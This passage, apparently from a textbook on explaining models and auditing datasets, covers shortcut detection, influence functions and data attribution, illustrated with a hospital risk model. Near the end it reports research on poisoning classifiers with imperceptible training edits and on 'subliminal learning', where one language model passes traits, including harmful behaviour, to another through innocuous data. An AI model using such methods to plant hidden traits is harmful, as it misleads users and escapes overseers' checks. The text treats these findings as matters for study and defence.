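The scanner's importance of 0.0192 at hospital 1 is an average over all patients, but shuffling its values raises the squared error by 0.24 for patients with portable scans and by only 0.01 for everyone else. A committee should recompute importance within each group it cares about, with enough patients in each for the intervals to be useful.

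At hospital 2, permutation importance ranks lactate first and breathing second, and gives the scanner zero importance. At hospital 1, the scanner comes a close second. A doctor would find the hospital 2 ranking more sensible, but the model's estimates are correct at hospital 1 and not at hospital 2.

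## Using explanations to find faults in a dataset

Fixing the example model does not fix hospital 1's records, which can mislead the next team that trains a model on them. So when an explanation shows a model relying on something odd, it is worth asking what in the data led to it. Some of the best-known successes of explanation tools began with this question.

### Early discoveries

Ribeiro and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in the online posts about atheism and Christianity. Their classifier had done far worse on web pages than on held-out posts, and LIME's explanations showed why. The classifier gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the posts' headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier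 then relied on the names of frequent posters. Many researchers had published classifiers trained on these data without noticing the problem, and people in an earlier study had also missed it when they looked through many of a classifier's mistakes.

Internet workers could use explanations to clean the data as well as to pick the better of two classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues showed them ten explained posts and asked which words to delete before retraining. Ten workers each produced a classifier, five new workers revised each of those, and a third round brought the total to 250. Each chain of three workers deleted about 200 words in just under 11 minutes. The final classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers did not know existed.

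In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including wrong ones for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

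That is a large change, but every student saw a bad classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would also have made them distrust a good one. The students had also all taken a machine learning course, and snow is easy to recognize as irrelevant.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Some of the horse pictures in a standard collection carried a photographer's copyright tag, and a classifier had come to rely on it. The Clever Hans of the title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back layer by layer and divides it among the units that contributed, until every pixel has a share.

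Since nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one by one, they also developed a way of grouping them, called spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy:

1. Make a heatmap for every image and, if necessary, shrink it.
2. Calculate the similarity of each pair of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ, for example as exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²), and keep only the links between close neighbors.
3. Use the resulting network of links to give each heatmap a position in a space with few dimensions.
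4. Look for clusters in that space, and inspect some images from each.

A cluster of horse pictures whose heatmaps all highlight the same corner is hard to overlook.

Medical images contain many similar shortcuts. Badgeley and colleagues (2019) found that a network for detecting hip fractures relied on which scanner took the X-ray. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used heatmaps to study networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The heatmaps highlighted text markers and other areas outside the lungs, and the networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

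### Shortcuts planted on purpose

We can't tell from success stories how often explanations miss a shortcut, because nobody can report a shortcut they didn't notice. To measure this, researchers need to know what a model relies on. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore planted the shortcuts themselves.

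One of their tasks was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. They added a hospital tag to the training images from one stage, pre-puberty. In other versions they added a striped pattern or blurred the background instead. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they calculated what they call a spurious score:

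score = P(prediction with the shortcut added is class j | prediction without it is not class j)

Here j is the class that had the shortcut in training. A network with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut. A network counted as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every shortcut and every class.

They then compared heatmaps with a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the ranges across four heatmap methods for the hand X-rays:

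| Heatmaps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut network on images with the shortcut, and an ideal map showing only the shortcut | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Shortcut network and normal network, both on images without the shortcut | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Shortcut network and normal network, both on images with the shortcut | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

Heatmaps reveal a visible tag if the explained image contains it, but they hardly show blur (first row). They can also cause false alarms (last row). The heatmaps of normal networks looked fairly similar to those of networks that relied on the tag. They also had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map of the tag alone, although the normal networks ignored the tag.

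The middle row is most relevant to an inspector who does not know about the shortcut and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert her to it. But three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, which is weak similarity on their scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. The table does not show how much the maps of two normal networks differ from each other, so it is hard to know what an inspector would notice.

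They also tried TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's output responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between the networks, so an inspector would have to think of testing for the tag to find it this way. Ranking training examples by their influence on a prediction had much the same limitation.

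Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on a scale from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
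| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions and 3 if they saw any kind of explanation. The explanations made them less confident, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so they did not reject the model. The median fell to 2 only for people who had both a warning and TCAV. Influential examples did not help people tell the models apart, since both got a 3. The medians are crude, and people with a warning but no explanation oddly rated the shortcut model above the normal one.

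### Traces that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even if people fail to see it. They also object to the similarity measures. In a simple test of their own, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the first row of the heatmap table, and ideal heatmaps scored 1.000. Their alternative replaces the human inspector with a program:

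1. Train 100 models on images with a planted shortcut and 100 on clean images.
2. Explain predictions from 70 models of each kind.
3. Train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model produced it.
4. Test the classifier on explanations from the other 30 models of each kind.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. The images were simple computer-generated shapes, and the shortcuts were a small square, a stripe and random noise. With heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, the classifier scored between 0.72 and 0.83 for flat shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 for three-dimensional ones.

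The most surprising results came from images that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to the class it went with. Scores on these images were still 0.59 to 0.69 for flat shapes and 0.98 to 1.00 for three-dimensional ones. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that a person could use to identify which kind of model had produced them.

The result shows that explanations of ordinary images can contain traces of a shortcut, but it is less useful to a hospital. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each shortcut, using 140 models that they already knew to have it or not. A hospital could train 70 models with the scanner shortcut and 70 without it only if it already knew about the shortcut. A more useful experiment would train the classifier on some shortcuts and test it on others.

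### Marks that stand out

Normal networks whose heatmaps highlight a tag are a bigger problem than they may seem. If a heatmap highlights a tag whether or not the network relies on it, then discoveries like the one about the horse pictures need better evidence than a heatmap. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained networks on three versions of the data:

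- **Informative:** the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **Balanced:** it was on half of each.
- **Absent:** no photograph had it.

The first group of networks used the watermark. On the scale where guessing gives 0.5, they scored 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance but 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each test image, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five heatmap methods. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it for all three groups of networks. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative or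 balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%.

That last figure leaves out the networks that had never seen a watermark. With them included, the training data explain 8% to 31% of the variation. But this doesn't help someone looking for shortcuts, because the networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most importance. A simple edge detector, which involves no network, also highlighted the watermark.

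The researchers next reversed how brightness was stored, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low numbers. The pictures showed the same things, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. Yet two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one form of LRP, now gave the bright watermark less importance than the rest of the image. The formulas probably explain part of this. For example, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline, so if the baseline is zero, pixels with high numbers tend to get more importance.

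A network can also use a watermark legitimately. If the mark covers part of a dog, the network may need to detect the mark and subtract it to recognize the dog. Statisticians call a feature a suppressor if it carries no information about the label but helps remove noise from a feature that does. Similarly, a network that reads X-rays might use signs of a portable scanner to correct for poorer contrast, and removing that ability would make it perform worse.

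Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, which may have hidden some differences. The watermark should count as evidence for "dog" in a network that relies on it, but there is no reason it should in one trained on balanced data. They also tested only one common type of network, with each method at its default settings. Still, one of those methods was LRP with the settings used for the horse pictures, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a classifier relies on it.

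The conclusion about the horses still holds because Lapuschkin and colleagues had evidence from edited pictures as well as heatmaps. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognized the horse. It also classified a picture of a car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto it.

### Finding the affected images and repairing the model

Once a team knows that a dataset contains a shortcut, it still has to find the affected images and correct the model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested methods for both tasks under conditions that resemble medical research. Most of the datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In one version of each, 98% of one class had the shortcut and 98% of the other class did not. The exceptions formed two groups of 10 images each,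 with only two images from each group available for validation.

The table shows results for that version and for a real dataset of ovarian follicles, in which larger follicles tend to be more mature. The group average is the mean accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut. The last column shows this average after correction with the most successful method.

| Task (shortcut) | Validation accuracy | Group average on test images | Worst group | Group average after correction |
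| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of a square | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's color cast) | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of follicles (size) | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | 83.9% |

The cancer classifier correctly classified 99% of the validation images, but it did little better than guessing when all four groups were equally common.

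To find the affected images, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, the method that grouped the horse pictures. It worked almost perfectly for the squares. In one version of the smiling task, the rare group had 10 images, but SpRAy put 30 in it, and only 20% of those belonged there. It never separated the blond-hair images by gender, and often grouped them by background color instead. With the tissue images, a black bar across a few pictures interfered with grouping by color cast. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers adjusted the settings many times and then drew the groups by hand on a plot. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have done the same.

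The most successful correction method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, does not need these groups. A program alters each image until the classifier changes its answer, and an expert judges whether the altered image belongs to the other class. If the program has only faded the watermark and the person is still smiling, the researchers add the altered image to the training data with its original label. They then retrain the classifier's last layer. This method had the best group average in six of nine tests but made no difference on a second version of the cancer task. A model trained on balanced data served as the expert, and a human expert may be slower and less consistent. Bender also helped to invent the method, so a test by an independent team would be useful.

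Simpler methods may do nearly as well if there are enough exceptions to the shortcut. For the follicles, where even the smallest group had 93 training images, retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group reached 82.7% with the true groups, but only 76.1% with SpRAy's groups. Another method, which penalizes the network for responding to the shortcut, fell from 79.8% to 68.8% with the same change, below the uncorrected classifier. A hospital that knows which shortcut its classifier uses should therefore first try to collect more data from patients who break the pattern.

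### Testing a suspected shortcut

These studies suggest using explanations to get ideas about what might be wrong, then testing each idea directly. The committee could proceed as follows:

1. Name a suspected shortcut.
2. Insert it into some records and remove it from others, and measure how the model's output changes.
3. Test the model on patients for whom the shortcut and the outcome are unrelated.
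4. Train a new model on the suspected part of the data alone.

Explanations can help identify a possible fault in the dataset, especially for patients with unusual features, and so can groups of similar heatmaps. The people who collected the data may be a better source. For example, a radiographer at hospital 1 could tell the committee who gets portable scans.

Suppose again that the example model raises an alarm when its estimate is 0.35 or more. The committee takes all the patients with ordinary scans who do not trigger the alarm and changes their scans to portable. All of them now trigger it, so the spurious score is 100%. Changing portable scans to ordinary ones lowers each estimate by 0.50.

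The same test on lactate gives a score of 50%, because high lactate sets off the alarm only in patients who are also breathing fast. The two scores don't show that lactate is a real sign of danger and the scanner is not. Adebayo and colleagues note that deciding a signal is spurious takes expertise in the subject.

Insertion is harder with images. Pasting the word "PORTABLE" onto an X-ray tests whether a network responds to the word, but the network might respond to the patient's position or the contrast instead. If the output doesn't change, the committee has ruled out only the mark it pasted. The committee should also paste an irrelevant mark of the same size to check whether any strange object changes the output.

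A model can respond to a feature without performing any worse, as with a suppressor. Testing the model on data where the feature no longer predicts the outcome can show whether the response does harm. Clark and colleagues found that networks trained on balanced data did equally well whether the watermark was informative, uninformative or missing, so nothing needed repair. The example model fails this test because, among patients at hospital 2 who do not deteriorate, it raises an alarm for all of those with portable scans but only 20% of the others.

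If the committee has only hospital 1's records, it can compare the same groups there, but one group is small. Only 1% of the hospital's patients have a portable scan and do not deteriorate, so 1,000 records contain about ten such patients. External validation can break many links at once, including ones that nobody suspected, but a poor result does not show which broken link caused it.

### Training on the suspected part alone

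Insertion tests a finished model. Researchers can also test whether the data contain a shortcut that a future model could use, by removing everything that ought to matter and training a model on what remains. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) did this with five collections of recordings used to develop speech tests for illness. An earlier study had detected Alzheimer's disease in another collection with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silences between words.

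They used software to find the parts of each recording without speech, joined them and trained a classifier on the result. They also trained classifiers on the first second of each recording, which often contains no speech from the patient, and on whole recordings. The table shows weighted F1 scores for one way of turning sound into features. This score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.

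| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Whole recording | First second | Silence only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

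TORGO looks the most suspicious, since the classifier detected a speech disorder slightly better without the speech. But the collection has only 15 speakers, and a fifth of them were held out, so the result depends on about three people. The depression scores are less impressive than they look, because 76% of the participants were not depressed, and labeling everyone as not depressed would score about 0.66. The UCLASS result shows that silence can reveal where a recording was made, so a shortcut could arise if patients and healthy volunteers were recorded in different rooms. It does not concern illness, since everyone in that collection stutters.

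In MDVR-KCL, silence alone does no better than guessing, which suggests there is no shortcut, but with a different set of features and noise-reduction software it scored 0.87, as high as any result from whole recordings with those features. Results that vary this much in a collection of 37 people neither prove nor rule out a shortcut. Silence could also contain real medical information, such as the sound of breathing, and Jouaiti and Ma do not claim that shortcuts explain all of the accuracy.

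They also calculated Shapley values for TORGO, which ranked loudness as the most important feature. Loudness depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker, so they adjusted all the recordings to the same overall level. After this adjustment, the classifier trained on silence still scored 0.92. The explanation had identified one plausible shortcut, but removing it left enough other information for the classifier to classify the recordings well. A hospital should therefore repeat the test after each correction.

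The same idea works for images. Jouaiti and Ma describe a study of COVID-19 classifiers in which covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not reduce the accuracy of some models. Similarly, Zech and colleagues ranked X-rays only by hospital.

A shortcut that affects few patients can pass this test. At hospital 1, a model given only the type of scan would score 0.55 on Zech and colleagues' scale, barely better than guessing, because 96% of patients have the same type. Yet the type of scan adds 0.50 to the estimates for the other 4%. The committee should check the outcomes of patients with the suspected feature as well as the overall score. At hospital 1, 75% of patients with portable scans deteriorate, compared with 25% of the rest.

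### Missing patients and wrong labels

Some faults leave nothing unusual in the records for an explanation to highlight. Suppose hospital 1 sends everyone with liver failure to a specialist center. The liver clears lactate from the blood, so these patients can have high lactate for a different reason than the patients the model learned from. If hospital 2 treats such a patient, the model adds 0.20 for her lactate, as it would for anyone else's. The explanation is faithful and looks sensible. It would look the same if the training data had included hundreds of patients with liver failure and shown the same risk. Explaining every record from hospital 1 would not help, because none of them describes a patient like her.

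Labels that are wrong in a consistent way are just as hard to see. Suppose staff at hospital 1 fail to record a quarter of all deteriorations, regardless of the patient's features. Training on those records would give:

risk = 0.075 + 0.15L + 0.075R + 0.375S

Every estimate is now a quarter too low, but each feature's share of the explanation is unchanged, and lactate still counts for twice as much as breathing. A held-out test would not reveal the error either, because its labels have the same gap. Insertion would still expose the scanner but not the missing deteriorations.

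Explanations are more useful when the errors are correlated with a feature. If staff missed deteriorations mainly in patients with fast breathing, the model would give breathing too little weight. A doctor reading the explanations might notice this, but she might instead mistake it for a discovery about the disease.

To find these faults, the committee has to look outside the records. It can compare the number of patients of each kind in the dataset with the number on its own wards, and ask hospital 1 whom it transfers or excludes. It can also have clinicians check a random sample of labels against the full patient notes. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling explanations. If 4% of the labels are wrong, 74 checks will probably find an error, provided the notes contain the truth.

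## Tracing a prediction back to its training examples

A feature attribution explains an estimate using the patient's own measurements, while training data attribution uses the records of other patients in the training data. Training data attribution estimates how the output would change if the developers removed certain records or weighted them differently. This connects a single output to a dataset more directly than any other kind of explanation does.

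The basic question, known as leave-one-out, is how an estimate would differ if one record had been missing from the training data. Developers can answer it exactly by deleting the record, retraining the model and comparing the two estimates. But doing this for every record in a dataset of 20,000 patients would require retraining the model 20,000 times.

### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a statistical method from the 1970s and 1980s that estimates the answer without retraining the model. The method uses the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on a record. Here, a gradient is the rate at which a quantity changes as the parameters change, not as the patient's features change.

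1. Training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss. At that minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. Give one record z a little extra weight, ε. The gradient of its own loss, ∇L(z), now upsets the balance, and the minimum moves.
3. The distance it moves depends on how sharply the average loss curves, which the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives, measures. Balance returns when HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, so the parameters move by Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
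4. Removing the record from a dataset of n records means changing its weight by −1/n. The parameters then move by H⁻¹∇L(z)/n.
5. Multiplying by the gradient of the patient's output, ∇f(x), converts this into a change in the output:

change in output ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Suppose a model has seen ten outcomes, four of them 1 and six of them 0, and predicts their mean, 0.40, for everyone. Removing one of the 1s leaves three among nine, so the prediction falls to 0.333, a change of −0.067. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient of the output and the Hessian are both 1, and the gradient of the removed record's loss is 0.40 − 1 = −0.60. The formula divides this by ten, giving an estimated change of −0.060. The estimate is slightly too small because the exact answer divides by the nine remaining records, but the difference would hardly matter with 1,000 records.

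The derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training reached the bottom. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, and several papers, including *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), question the method on these grounds. Koh and Liang tried the method on a small image network that had not finished training, adding a correction to make the loss bowl-shaped. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual effects of removing them still had a correlation of 0.86.

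### The records behind one error

Koh and Liang also tested the method on records of 20,000 diabetic patients, which they used to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left four children, three of them readmitted. The new model misclassified many children in the test data. The reason was hard to find from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang picked a misclassified child at random and ranked the training records by their influence on that prediction, the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential records.

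The same approach can find the source of the scanner fault. Suppose the developers fitted the example model by least squares to 1,000 records from hospital 1. Of these, 40 have portable scans, and 30 of those 40 patients deteriorated. The model estimates a risk of 0.60 for a patient at hospital 2 who has a portable scan and neither of the other features, although her true risk is 0.10. Ranking the records by their influence on her estimate puts the 40 with portable scans at the top, each with an effect of about 0.002 to 0.02. A committee would then know which part of the dataset to examine. If it asked about a patient with an ordinary scan, the records with portable scans would not stand out.

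*Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions* (2019) combines the two kinds of explanation by averaging the feature attributions of the most influential records. For this patient, the scanner would dominate the average. Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura judged their method by how well it recovered the features used by a separate decision tree, which is weak evidence that it describes the model being examined.

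Influence can also help find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels on 4,147 emails sorted into spam and ordinary mail. They then ranked the emails by how much each influenced the model's error on that same email, and simulated a person checking the labels from the top of the list. This repaired the data with fewer checks than choosing emails at random or starting with those the model got most wrong. A record entered twice would also be easy to spot, because both copies would have the same score. But that score would understate their joint effect, since removing one copy leaves the other in place.

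Someone still has to notice what the top-ranked training records have in common. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers, influence rankings did not help people tell a faulty model from a sound one.

### Newer methods and how well they predict retraining

For the pneumonia network with almost seven million parameters, the Hessian would have about 48 trillion entries. Newer methods avoid computing it in full.

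*Datamodels* (2022) replaces the formula with an experiment. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output for one case. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which records were included, and each record's coefficient is its score. The regression's predictions almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 models trained on each new subset. However, as *DsDm* (2024) notes, training all those models takes a lot of computation.

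*TRAK* (2023) needs far fewer training runs. It treats the network as approximately linear and uses random projection to compress each record's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, which makes a version of the influence calculation practical. EK-FAC keeps the influence formula but approximates the Hessian with smaller matrices for each layer.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes a training record's influence on the output exactly by working backward through the training run. At each step, it calculates how the record's weight affected the parameters and, through them, the final output. It then adds up these effects across all steps.

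To score these methods, researchers remove a random 1% of the training data, retrain the model and record how its output changed. They repeat this for many random subsets and calculate the rank correlation between the real changes and those the method predicted. On an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the earlier methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

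Tracing many predictions with MAGIC takes a lot of compute, because each one needs three to five times as much as training the model. For a single prediction, MAGIC still needs much less compute than TRAK or EK-FAC, whose requirements hardly rise with the number of predictions. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to trace 500 predictions with only 50 or 100 backward passes, each covering a mixture of predictions. The table shows how well their most accurate low-compute method predicted the results of retraining.

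| Model | Backward passes | Score, 1% removed | Score, 5% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier | 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Image classifier | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Image classifier | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Small language model | 500 (MAGIC) | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Small language model | 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Small language model | 50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

A hospital investigating one serious error would therefore do better to get an exact answer for that case than approximate answers for hundreds of patients. It would need the supplier's help, because MAGIC requires the training data, the starting parameters and the order in which the program read the records. Some training programs also need changes before the method works. The answer applies only to that training run, and a model from another run on the same records could depend on them differently.

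### Effects that many records share

A method's score on random removals is weak evidence of how well it predicts the effect of removing a whole group. A random 1% of hospital 1's 1,000 records covers ten patients, usually none with a portable scan. A method can do very well on this test and still fail to predict what would happen if all 40 portable scans were removed.

Influence functions do fail here. Like MAGIC, they predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each record. For the 40 portable scans, these effects add up to roughly zero, because training settles where the upward push from the 30 patients who deteriorated balances the downward push from the ten who did not. But if the developers removed all 40 and retrained, the model would have no evidence about portable scans, the weight on S would be zero, and the patient's estimate would fall from 0.60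 to 0.10. The ranking finds the right records, but adding up their scores underestimates their combined effect.

Koh and Liang left open how a whole subpopulation, such as the patients of one hospital, influences a model. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence on any measurable behavior of a model, so a committee could ask which records influenced the average estimate for everyone with a portable scan. Adding up the scores of single records would still give the wrong figure for the influence of a group.

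Language models have a similar problem. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each one from. When one document stated a fact, TRAK found that document about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. When 50 documents stated it in different words, TRAK found less than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. A simple keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained unusual names.

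One cause is that the usual loss has almost no gradient where the model already gives the correct next word a high probability p, because the gradient includes the factor 1 − p. A document that the model has learned thoroughly can therefore get a low score. The share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document.

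Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used ordinary text. They trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. They then checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences were among those removed from the other model's training data. The best result was 86%, for sentences such as "There are few cars." For facts, it was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris but not France.

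Some of those sentences may still have helped. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences they had identified as supporting the facts, models still learned more than half of the facts that the full models had learned. The filter may have missed some relevant sentences, but a model can also learn a fact from indirect evidence. In that case, no short list of training examples is the complete source of the model's answer.

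Different methods also produce different lists of training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. Methods based on gradients, on the model's internal activity and on text similarity differed widely in which documents they identified as important. Researchers can rarely retrain a large language model hundreds of times to settle such differences, so many also score methods on tasks such as fact tracing, where the relevant documents are known.

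A high-ranked record is therefore worth investigating, and retraining without it and others like it can confirm its effect. A low-ranked record can still matter, because it may strongly affect another patient's prediction or share its effect with many similar records. No ranking can include the patients with liver failure whom hospital 1 sent elsewhere.

### Data that looks harmless

Even reading every training record would not always reveal how each one affects the model. Koh and Liang used influence functions to alter training images for a classifier of dogs and fish, so slightly that the images looked unchanged. They targeted, one at a time, the 591 test images that the classifier had got right. Altering one of the 1,800 training images reversed the prediction for 57% of these test images, and altering ten reversed it for all but one.

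That was a deliberate attack, but language models can also pass on traits without anyone intending it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. The basic experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, has four steps:

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
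2. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student about its favorite animal.

The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues also found that a teacher could pass on harmful behavior. They proved that if the two models start with the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, moves the student toward the teacher. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) have since found the effect in seven more kinds of task.

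It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its parameters. The share of answers naming wolves rose from 9% to 50% with an addition of one size. The share was only 13% when they left out the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They found no effect for dolphins.

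*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), however, did find an effect for dolphins, using ordinary language instead of numbers. After student models were trained on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of other texts, their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 points when the texts contradicted it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that traits often survived paraphrasing, so rewriting the data does not reliably remove them.

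So reading a dataset cannot prove it harmless, at least when one language model wrote it and a related model learns from it. Ranking the examples would probably not help much, because thousands of them may each carry a little of the trait. Egan and colleagues instead train copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and search for a change in the parameters that all the copies share. This recovered the animal preferences even though no one had specified what to look for. These findings give no reason to worry about a regression on lactate and breathing, but they matter if a supplier trains a language model on patient notes that another model wrote.

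### Records of how the dataset was made

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. Patient records need similar documentation. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do, describing its purpose, contents, collection, labeling and intended uses. For a hospital, the most useful entries give information that the records cannot.

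| Entry | Fault it could expose |
| --- | --- |
| Where each record came from, and any software that wrote or altered it | Notes written by a language model with an unwanted trait |
| Who is in the data, counted by group | A readmission model that learned about children from only four of them |
| How staff or software assigned the labels | X-rays labeled as pneumonia when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility |
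| Who was left out, and why | Patients with liver failure sent to another center |
| How staff chose each patient's tests and treatment | Asthma that seems protective because asthmatic patients went straight to intensive care |

A table of ages would have shown the problem with the readmission data without any influence calculation. Documentation can also describe people missing from the dataset, which attribution cannot do.

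But a datasheet contains only what the dataset's makers say about it. They may not know that colleagues failed to record a quarter of all deteriorations, and a supplier has a commercial reason not to disclose awkward exclusions. So besides checking labels against patient notes, the committee should compare the stated exclusions with admission registers and ask for the history of individual records as well as a summary of the dataset.

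## Judging the training process

Good records don't guarantee a good model. Most training programs make random choices, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of the records. A number called the seed determines these choices. Changing the seed while keeping the same data and code produces a different model, which may be just as accurate but base its predictions on different information in the records.

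### Equal accuracy, different reasons

Take again the case in which the patients who get portable scans at hospital 1 are exactly those confined to bed. The developers train a model on both features:

risk = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10R + wS + (0.50 − w)B

B is 1 for a bedridden patient. Every value of w gives the same estimates at hospital 1, so the data cannot determine w, and its value may depend on the random seed. Suppose also that hospital 2 has no bedridden patients because it sends them elsewhere.

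| Weight on scanner (w) | Weight on bed | Error at hospital 1 | Excess risk for portable scans at hospital 2 |
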